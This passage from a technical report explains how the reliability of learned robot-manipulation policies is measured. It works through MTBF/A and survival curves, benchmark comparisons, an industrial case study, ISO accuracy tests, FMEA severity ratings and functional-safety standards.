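If the lost item fell after five seconds and the software recorded it as another censored attempt, the calculation would treat it as an item the robot could still have placed, and the curve would reach 100% at 60 seconds. Arkhangelskiy instead records unrecoverable failures as successes at an infinite time, so they stay in the count and keep the curve below 100%. This applies to items outside the workspace, items still on the table at the end of a rollout, and the item the robot was handling when the operator triggered a safety stop.

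Kaplan-Meier estimation also assumes that the interrupted attempts had the same prospects as those still under way, which is doubtful here. Times within a rollout had a correlation of about 0.7, so a robot that was slow with one item tended to be slow with the next. The time limit therefore probably cuts off a disproportionate number of slow attempts, which would make the curves look somewhat too good. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole rollouts to get realistic error bars, but this doesn't remove the bias.

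### From the curve to MTBF/A

PhAIL's reliability measure is the mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A):

MTBF/A = RMST(τ) / (1 − F(τ))

The numerator of MTBF/A is the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time per attempt, with attempts unfinished at the time limit τ counted as τ. Suppose the limit is 240 seconds, 80% of attempts succeed in an average of 15 seconds, and the rest don't finish. The restricted mean is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 240 = 60 seconds, and MTBF/A is 60/0.2 = 300 seconds. This means that, on average, five attempts take 300 seconds in total and one of them doesn't finish.

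The formula also counts slow attempts as failures. If only a quarter of the unfinished attempts ended with a lost item or a safety stop, the time between those failures would be 60/0.05 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes instead of five. Arkhangelskiy's table labels 1 − F(τ) the hard-failure rate, but elsewhere the paper treats timeouts as recoverable.

The time limit has a large effect on MTBF/A. If the limit in the example were 120 seconds and the same 80% of attempts succeeded, the restricted mean would be 36 seconds and MTBF/A would be 180 seconds. The robot would look much less reliable even though it had not changed. Arkhangelskiy reports that MTBF/A also rises with the limit in the real data, while the number of items per hour falls.

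The formula also can't give a result below the time limit. A robot that never moves has a restricted mean of 240 seconds and a success rate of zero, so its MTBF/A is 240 seconds.

The company's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, gives an MTBF/A of 4.0 minutes for π0.5, 3.9 for GR00T, 3.6 for ACT and 2.7 for SmolVLA. A typical rollout had a four-minute limit, and 64% to 89% of rollouts, depending on the model, ended in a timeout, so these figures may reflect the limit as much as the robots. The values below four minutes must come from a different calculation or a shorter limit.

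The simulated results in *Habilis-β* have the same problem. A timeout counts as an intervention, and the time limits for the three tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so a motionless robot would average 20 seconds between interventions. One model with a success rate of 0.5% averaged 20.4 seconds. The version trained on fast demonstrations averaged 39 seconds, which looks less impressive when compared with the motionless robot's 20.

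### What PhAIL found

The table gives four measures computed from the same curves. The relative speed is the average human time divided by the model's average time, calculated for each object and then averaged across objects. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen attempt by the model is faster than a randomly chosen attempt by a person controlling the arm.

| Model | Average time per item, capped at 240 s | Speed relative to human | Placed within 30 s | Chance of beating human |
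|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | – | 2.7% |

People controlling the arm remotely averaged 10.5 seconds per item, so the best model was about seven times slower. This ratio reflects failures as well as speed, because every lost item adds 240 seconds to the total being averaged. Remote control is itself slower than working by hand. The launch post gives 330 items an hour for a person controlling the arm and 1,331 for a person using their hands.

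Each measure puts a different model first, with GR00T leading on average time, π0.5 on relative speed and ACT on the chance of beating a human. The difference between π0.5 and GR00T is well within the margin of error. ACT's move from third to first is more informative. It places more items very quickly but also leaves more unfinished, so its curve starts above the others and ends below them. ACT could reasonably suit a buyer who wants fast picks and has staff nearby, but probably not one who wants a robot to work alone.

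Arkhangelskiy tests whether two models differ at all by finding the largest vertical gap between their curves for each object and averaging the four gaps. This is a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 rollouts per model and object, and between π0.5 and ACT with 30. It couldn't separate π0.5 from GR00T, which Arkhangelskiy estimates would take about 45 rollouts. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds didn't reach 80% detection for any of these three pairs.

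Arkhangelskiy estimates that the curve test needs about one-thirtieth as many rollouts as a pass-or-fail test. This overstates the advantage because the pass-or-fail calculation assumes a difference of five percentage points in success, whereas the gaps between the curves averaged 12 to 18 points. In a fairer comparison, with both tests applied to the same data and 30 rollouts per model and object, the curve test detected a difference 90% of the time on average across all six pairs of models, compared with 66% for a test of success within 60 seconds. These rates come from resampling PhAIL's rollouts, so they assume the observed differences are real. The curve test also doesn't show which model is better, so users still have to choose a measure for that.

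The curves don't show what caused each failure. ACT lost the largest share of items outside the workspace (5.7%) but had the fewest safety stops, and SmolVLA had the most. The paper gives two sets of figures for safety stops (18.6% or 12.2% of rollouts for SmolVLA, and 2.0% or none for ACT), but the order is the same in both. The two kinds of failure may differ greatly in severity, and measures of time don't capture that difference.

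### When the failure rate isn't constant

A single MTBF describes a machine well only if its failure rate stays constant. Hardware's failure rate often rises with age because gears and bearings wear out. A policy's weights don't wear out, but its failure rate changes when something around it does, such as the lighting, the packaging or the position of a camera.

PhAIL measured the effect of one such change. When the outside camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the table, GR00T placed 57.8% of items and π0.5 placed 51.1%. When the camera was on the opposite side, where the other bin partly blocked its view, the ranking reversed, with GR00T placing 35.6% and π0.5 placing 45.0%.

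Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005), in *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, proposed including operating conditions in the mean time to failure. Combining conditions requires averaging the failure rates, weighted by operating time, rather than the MTBFs. Suppose a robot fails once every ten hours in daylight and once an hour under evening lighting. If it spends half its time in each, its failure rate is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 per hour and its MTBF is 1.8 hours, not the 5.5 hours obtained by averaging the two MTBFs. In winter, with evening lighting for three-quarters of the time, the MTBF would drop to 1.3 hours with no change to the robot.

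Failures also come in clusters. *Habilis-β* reports that models trained on separate attempts can do well in single trials but deteriorate quickly when they repeat a task without a reset, because small errors accumulate in the scene. In its real-robot test, the operator reshuffled the supply bins after five interventions in a row. This rule is sensible, but it raises the measured time between interventions by ending the worst clusters early.

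When failures cluster, the formula for the chance of a failure-free hour no longer holds. A robot with six failures in the first hour and none in the next five has an MTBF of one hour, as does a robot that fails at random once an hour on average. The formula gives both a 37% chance of a failure-free hour, but the first robot had five such hours out of six. A plot of total failures against running time makes clustering easy to spot, since a constant failure rate gives a roughly straight line.

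Standard calculations also assume that a repair leaves the machine as good as new. The National Research Council considers this doubtful for complex hardware, where replacing one part leaves the other old parts in place. The assumption may be realistic for a policy without memory, provided the person helping restores the whole scene. If they pick up the dropped can but leave the clutter that caused the drop, the robot is no less likely to fail than before.

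### Reliability growth

A machine under development should fail less often over time as engineers find and fix its faults. Reliability growth models describe this improvement. The most common one assumes that the expected number of failures after a total test time T is

N(T) = μT^β

so that the failure rate is μβT^(β−1). If β is below 1, the rate falls as testing continues. With μ = 2 and β = 0.5, the team would expect 20 failures in the first 100 hours and 20 more in the next 300. The MTBF would be 10 hours at the 100-hour mark and 20 hours at the 400-hour mark.

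A second type of model gives each kind of failure its own rate. Suppose a robot fails ten times in 100 hours, six times because it grasps two bags at once and four times for other reasons. A fix that prevents 80% of the double grasps lowers the total to 5.2 failures and raises the MTBF from 10 hours to about 19. This assumes that the fix causes no new failures. If it caused five more failed insertions per 100 hours, the total would be 10.2 failures and the MTBF would be about 9.8 hours, slightly worse than before the fix.

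The National Research Council warns that fixing software sometimes introduces new defects, so the software's reliability often doesn't improve steadily. Fine-tuning a policy carries the same risk, since retraining it for one task can affect its performance on all the others.

### A test case at Siemens

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve a policy in this way at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A two-armed robot running π0.5 had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a gap in a cardboard package, far enough down for the lid to close.

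The team worked on site for about two weeks. It started with an easy version of the task and removed restrictions in stages.

| Round | Demonstrations | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | Few bags, contents settled on one side, every bag easy to reach |
| 2 | 199 | Some bags need moving before a safe grasp |
| 3 | 1,401 | Dense piles and scrambled contents, as in production |

After each round, the team retrained the original π0.5 on all the data collected so far. It also recorded 242 demonstrations of recovery from mistakes such as a failed grasp. The policy had to reach 70% success before the next round could begin. This process closely resembles the cycle of testing, analysing and fixing that growth models describe.

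The results "did not meet expectations". The paper gives no overall success rate, but it breaks down the failures from two final trials, each with a bin of 30 bags in production conditions. Part of the contents stayed on top of the product in 65% of failures, and the robot grasped several bags at once in 23%. The percentages for the separate trials fit either 13 failures in each or 26 in each, which would mean a success rate of about 57% or 13%. Both are below the 70% that the policy had to reach in the earlier rounds.

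The task had also become harder, so plotting these results as a growth curve could make it look as if the extra training had made the policy worse. Growth models generally assume that only the fixes change between tests, and the National Research Council notes that reliability can appear to fall when engineers move from gentle tests to realistic ones. At Siemens, the conditions, the data and the training method had all changed by the third round, when the team switched from adjusting a small set of added weights to retraining the whole model.

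The study shows that a standard growth curve doesn't fit this way of working, but it can't show whether fixing one failure caused others. To find out, the team would have had to keep a fixed set of scenes from each round, rerun them after every retraining and count each kind of failure separately. Retraining from the original model on all the data should help preserve earlier skills, but nobody measured whether it did.

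Collecting more demonstrations also couldn't fix some of the failures. The team traced a large share of them to cameras with a poor view of the bag. It had also given up on shaking the bag to settle its contents, partly because a policy without memory struggles with repeated motions. A growth model can account for faults that nobody plans to fix, but those faults limit reliability, and extending the curve past that limit would be unjustified. The National Research Council accepts growth models for planning tests and tracking progress but doesn't support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation.

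### Figures from working robots

Figures for time between failures in everyday use are still hard to find. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms. The company Figure says its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This success rate doesn't show how long a robot could work before somebody had to step in. The 96% success rate on the Mercedes-Benz line can't be converted into a time either without the number of attempts per hour.

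Companies with robots at customers' sites presumably keep such records. Agility Robotics, which runs humanoids in warehouses, explained its methods in a March 2026 talk, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026), but the published summary has no failure figures.

The closest substitutes are short tests. *Habilis-β* reports a one-hour run in which a real humanoid packed items into boxes on a moving conveyor. It completed 124 tasks and averaged 137 seconds between interventions, compared with 46 seconds for a standard π0.5. The hour included only about 26 interventions, so even if the intervention rate was constant, the true average could be from about 95 to 210 seconds.

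The napkin-folding robot with the 99.4% success rate did far better, failing about once every 4.8 hours, but it folded only about 35 napkins an hour. At 500 an hour, the same success rate would mean a failure every 20 minutes.

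## Grading accuracy, severity and safety functions

Mean time between failures counts a bag that sticks out of its box the same as a glass that shatters at somebody's feet. Robot engineers also measure how far from its target an arm stops, rate how much harm each kind of failure could do, and classify safety equipment by how reliably it prevents injuries. These methods are older than VLA models, and some suit learned policies much better than others.

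### Accuracy and repeatability

The usual test of a robot arm's precision is ISO 9283, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 1998 edition, *Manipulating industrial robots*, is still in force. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as being at the close of a periodic review.

The test sends the arm to the same pose, meaning a position and an orientation, many times. In a draft of its new robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025) defines pose accuracy as the difference between the commanded pose and the mean of the poses that the robot attains. Pose repeatability is how closely the attained poses agree with one another. For position, the formulas are

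accuracy = distance from the commanded position to the mean attained position

repeatability = l̄ + 3s

where l̄ is the average distance of the attained positions from their own mean, and s is the standard deviation of those distances. Lower is better for both. According to Hexagon's *ISO 9283 Summary*, a set of slides on measuring robots, testers use five positions and 30 cycles, with the arm at full speed and carrying its full rated load.

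Here are two invented robots, each of which visits a point at 100 mm four times.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attained positions (mm) | 102.96, 102.98, 103.02, 103.04 | 97, 98, 102, 103 |
| Mean | 103 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 3 mm | 0 mm |
| Repeatability | 0.06 mm | 4.2 mm |

Robot A is repeatable but inaccurate. An engineer can correct its error by commanding 97 mm instead of 100 mm. This doesn't work for robot B, because its error changes from one visit to the next. Factories can often ignore an error like robot A's, because a programmer moves the arm to the right place by hand and stores that position for the robot to return to. Good arms are very repeatable. A test described on the robotics website Robohub measured a repeatability of 0.020 mm for a small industrial arm, exactly what its maker had specified.

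### Placement without a commanded pose

ISO defines a command pose as one that comes from the task program, which a person writes for a specific job. A VLA robot has no such program. An engineer can still test its arm and controller under ISO 9283, but the result wouldn't show whether the policy chose the right target. An arm with a repeatability of 0.02 mm can still put a cup five centimetres from its coaster if the policy chose the wrong target.

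Some tasks define a target pose, such as pushing a connector into a socket or setting a part on a marked spot. For these tasks, an engineer can measure where the object ends up relative to the target over many rollouts. A consistent offset could mean that a camera has moved, and a simple correction might remove it. Reducing a wide spread would require better training or hardware.

The formulas can give misleading results for learned policies. Suppose a robot is meant to put a cup in the centre of a tray, but places it 10 cm to the left in half of its rollouts and 10 cm to the right in the other half. The mean position is the centre, so the accuracy is a perfect 0 cm, although every cup was 10 cm from the target. A plot of the individual placements would reveal the problem.

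Thirty cycles are also too few to find occasional large errors. If a policy reaches for the wrong spot once in 50 attempts, there is a 55% chance that it won't do so in 30 attempts. Rollouts in which the robot drops the object have no meaningful final placement, so failing at all the difficult placements could raise a robot's measured accuracy. The engineer therefore has to report the success rate next to the accuracy.

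Many household tasks have no exact target. In the "move near" task that Valle and colleagues used, any position within five centimetres of the other object was equally good. There is no ideal point from which to measure error, but the distance to the edge of the permitted area would still show how narrowly a robot succeeded.

Two of the less familiar tests in ISO 9283 might transfer to VLA robots better than the basic one. The exchangeability test gives five robots of the same type the same commands and measures the largest distance between their mean positions. Running one policy on five robots in the same way would show how much small differences in camera mounting matter. The drift test starts with a cold robot and repeats the measurement for up to eight hours. The same schedule could show whether a VLA robot's placement gets worse as the daylight changes.

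### Rating a dropped glass

Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) considers that harm before a failure happens. A team lists the ways a machine could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

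Suppose a household robot is carrying a wet glass and the glass slips out of its gripper. Broken glass could cut someone, so the team rates severity at 9. It expects this to happen occasionally and rates occurrence at 4. A camera checks the grasp but often misses a weak grip on transparent objects, so the team rates detection at 6. The table compares these ratings with those for a plastic cup.

| | Wet glass | Plastic cup |
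|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Slips while the robot carries it | Slips while the robot carries it |
| Effect | Sharp fragments near people | Somebody has to pick it up |
| Existing check | Camera checks the grasp | None |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 8 |
| Detection | 6 | 9 |
| Risk priority number | 216 | 216 |

The two rows get the same score, though few people would consider them equally urgent. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not three times as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. If the team had rated this kind of injury 10 instead of 9, the glass would have scored 240 and moved ahead of the cup, although neither risk would have changed.

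In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that stopped multiplying the three ratings into a risk priority number. It instead uses a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. The table gives severity the most weight, so a frequent nuisance can't easily outrank a rare injury. Keeping the ratings separate also makes it clearer which one a remedy would change. Rubber pads on the gripper could lower the occurrence rating for the glass but not its severity, which switching to plastic tumblers would lower.

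A learned failure alarm might improve the detection rating, but only if it goes off while the robot can still put the glass down. The detectors that Podolinsky and colleagues tested on a real arm caught only about a quarter of failures in time on new tasks. An alarm like that should get a detection rating close to 10 for such tasks.

The harm penalties in the RoboGrade score (none, half a point or two points) are also a severity scale. They apply to what happened in one run, whereas an FMEA rates what could plausibly happen. If the glass lands on a rug and doesn't break, the robot loses half a point, but the severity in the FMEA stays at 9. The RoboGrade scale is also coarser, because it puts a large spill in the same class as contact with a person.

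The score also involves arithmetic on ordered categories. In an unfinished task, one severe harm subtracts half of the possible progress points. But Navasardyan and colleagues adjusted their weights until the results matched people's judgement, whereas risk priority numbers are not checked this way. The researchers' event labels could also help a team set its occurrence ratings. In their collection, 33.2% of recordings include a harmful event, but a team would need the rate for its own robot.

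### Listing the failures of a learned policy

In an FMEA, engineers can only rate failures that somebody has listed. For ordinary machinery, they make the list by asking how each part could fail. A motor, for example, can jam, overheat or lose power. A policy has billions of weights, and no engineer can look at one and name the failure it would cause, so the list has to come mainly from watching the robot fail.

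Podolinsky and colleagues published a list of ten failure modes, including failed grasps, failed placements and lack of progress, as part of a dataset of 3,180 rollouts by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the videos to assign each failure to one mode. Labelling cost about one cent per failed rollout, so a company could afford it for every robot in service. The team also suggests a use that resembles an FMEA, in which the detector predicts three likely modes and the robot could respond to the riskiest.

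These modes describe what the robot did wrong but not why. A missed grasp could result from a blocked camera, an unfamiliar object or a misunderstood instruction, and each cause needs a different fix. At the Siemens factory, for example, many failures came from the cameras' poor view of the bag.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, separate the cause of a failure from the conditions in which it occurs and from its effect on the mission. They built their taxonomy from reports on about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot, covering roughly 5,400 hours of operation. On one dive, drag from an externally mounted methane sensor made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. It wandered from its planned lines but still surveyed all the required depths, and the operators limited its speed on later dives.

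In the taxonomy's terms, the cause was hardware, the condition was high speed and the effect was a deviation rather than an aborted mission. A success check would have missed this failure. Sentry's behaviour doesn't come from a VLA model, so the proportions of its failures are weak evidence about learned policies. The separate entry for conditions is still worth copying, because a policy may fail only with wet glass or in evening light.

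Sorting failures into categories is also partly subjective. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classify the reports. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 cases (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

A team can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not on its list of failures by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a robot has failed 200 times and six kinds of failure have each occurred once, the estimated chance is 3%. This works only while the tasks, surroundings and policy stay the same.

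The training process is easier to analyse than the finished policy, because engineers can list its steps. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, includes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of offline training among its methods. For the household robot, one row of the FMEA table could cover the collection of demonstrations, with the lack of any recording of a wet glass as the failure mode, a weak grip as the effect, and a checklist of materials and surfaces as the remedy. Such an analysis can't find every weakness in the policy, but it can prevent some of them.

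### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

When a failure could injure somebody, engineers usually add a safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there. For example, a laser scanner might stop a robot arm when a person comes too close. ISO 13849-1 grades how reliable a safety function is using performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4.

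Both scales depend partly on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when somebody needs it. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but in a safe way. The table shows the bands for functions that operate continuously or often.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
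| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – | 4 |

A safety function needs a suitable architecture as well as a low failure rate. ISO 13849-1 grades architecture in categories. In a category 3 design, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually means two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* notes that IEC 62061, the related standard for machinery, uses hardware fault tolerance instead of categories.

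The benefit of a second channel depends on whether the two channels fail independently. Suppose each of two relays fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the robot checks both every eight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both relays fail within the same eight hours is (8 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, which averages 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both relays at once, perhaps because their cabinet overheats, these shared failures add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 250 times as much.

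Running a second learned policy adds less safety if both policies share a base model, because they also share its errors. Two policies from different developers might fail more independently, but this would need to be demonstrated.

The standards also cover the development process, because some failures are systematic rather than random. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the machine can remove it. Engineers can look up how quickly a relay wears out, but a programming error causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so its rate depends on the machine's surroundings. Developers of safety functions therefore have to document their requirements, reviews and tests. Most of a policy's mistakes resemble programming errors, but engineers can't trace them to a faulty line of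 code.

### Three million hours without a failure

Testing alone can't realistically establish such low failure rates. If the failure rate is constant, the calculation is the same as for a lower limit on MTBF. Supporting a rate of no more than one dangerous failure per million hours at 95% confidence requires a failure-free test of length T:

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

Reaching the boundary between levels c and d would take 3.0 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one robot or about four months for a fleet of 1,000. Reaching the boundary between d and e would take ten times as long. If the test plan allowed for one dangerous failure and one occurred, the requirement for the first boundary would rise to 4.7 million hours.

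Those hours would also have to include situations where a failure could hurt someone, such as when children are near the robot, and the count would restart after every retraining.

Makers of conventional safety functions avoid this problem by calculating the failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts and how they work together. They also introduce faults on purpose to check that the function responds. No table of failure rates exists for the weights of a neural network, so VLA developers can't do the same calculation.

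### Separate protection for a learned policy

ISO and IEC's technical report considers three uses of AI in functional safety. AI can form part of a safety function, help people design one, or control a machine that conventional safety functions protect. A VLA robot fits the third use most easily, because the safety level then applies to the safety functions and not to the policy.

Suppose a policy moves dangerously close to a person once every 100 hours, and a separate scanner and stop system fails dangerously once every ten million hours. An accident can happen only after the scanner and stop system fails. If nobody notices the fault, a dangerous movement will probably follow within days, so accidents happen about once every ten million hours. If the policy made dangerous movements every 1,000 hours instead, the accident rate would be nearly the same. Engineers can therefore protect people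 from this hazard without knowing exactly how often the policy makes dangerous movements.

The arrangement works only if the protection is separate from the policy. If the scanner software ran on the policy's computer, one crash could disable both. The stop must also always override the policy's commands, even when the policy is very confident.

A learned alarm is much harder to grade as a safety function. For safety functions needed less than once a year, even the lowest level in IEC 61508 requires the function to work more than 90% of the times it is needed. Podolinsky and colleagues guaranteed only 35% for their detector. Such an alarm can still prevent broken dishes and save an operator's time, but it shouldn't be the only protection for people near the robot.

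Conventional protection also has limits, because it restricts how a robot moves, while many household hazards depend on what the robot is doing. A force limit reduces the harm from a collision but offers little protection if the robot is holding a knife. A scanner can stop the arm when somebody approaches but can't detect that the robot has poured bleach into a drinking glass. Stopping may also cause harm, since a two-legged robot that loses power can fall over.

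### The current robot safety standards

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete applications, including the gripper and the workplace. Both 2011 editions have lapsed. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that the new versions are harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive.

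The 2011 edition required performance level d with category 3 for safety-related controls in general. IBF Solutions explains that the new edition has largely dropped this rule and assigns levels to individual safety functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required functions in Part 1, up from a few in 2011. It makes sense that these need not all be equally reliable, since an emergency stop and a minor speed limit protect against very different harms.

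ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) has a binding annex on safety functions. Mitsubishi Electric describes an annex in Part 2 that sorts these functions into required, optional and conditional ones. Published summaries disagree about whether this annex is binding. IBF Solutions calls it informative, while IDEC, a supplier of safety equipment, lists the performance requirements as normative, so a buyer would need to check the standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 3* (2026), which will give official guidance on Part 2, is still a committee draft.

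Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. According to IDEC, a robot's class depends on its moving mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and determines the required level of safety. None of these three properties depends on whether a learned policy or a hand-written program controls the arm. ISO's summary of the main changes lists cybersecurity and work alongside people but does not mention learned control.

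The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be suitable for work near people. This reasoning fits VLA robots, since the same arm and policy may be harmless with a towel and dangerous with a knife. Ando (2026), in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, similarly argues for judging the policy together with the robot's body, the site, the people's work and the safety equipment. But a general-purpose robot is attractive because its owner can give it jobs that nobody assessed in advance. An engineer would have to limit the permitted jobs or design the protection for the most dangerous one.

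ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover a robot in a family kitchen. In mid-2026, ISO's revised safety standard for service robots was at the final draft stage. Its standard for industrial robots that must keep their balance, including legged robots, was at the earlier committee draft stage.

Guidance on AI in safety functions is also unfinished. The 2024 technical report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, and the certification company Nemko points out that the report provides no numerical link between AI and safety integrity levels. According to the report, continued learning undermines earlier tests because the system's behaviour drifts from what engineers verified.

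ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned series of technical specifications on functional safety and AI systems. Its first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and the use of AI to design and verify safety functions, according to the project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, Germany's standards body. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.
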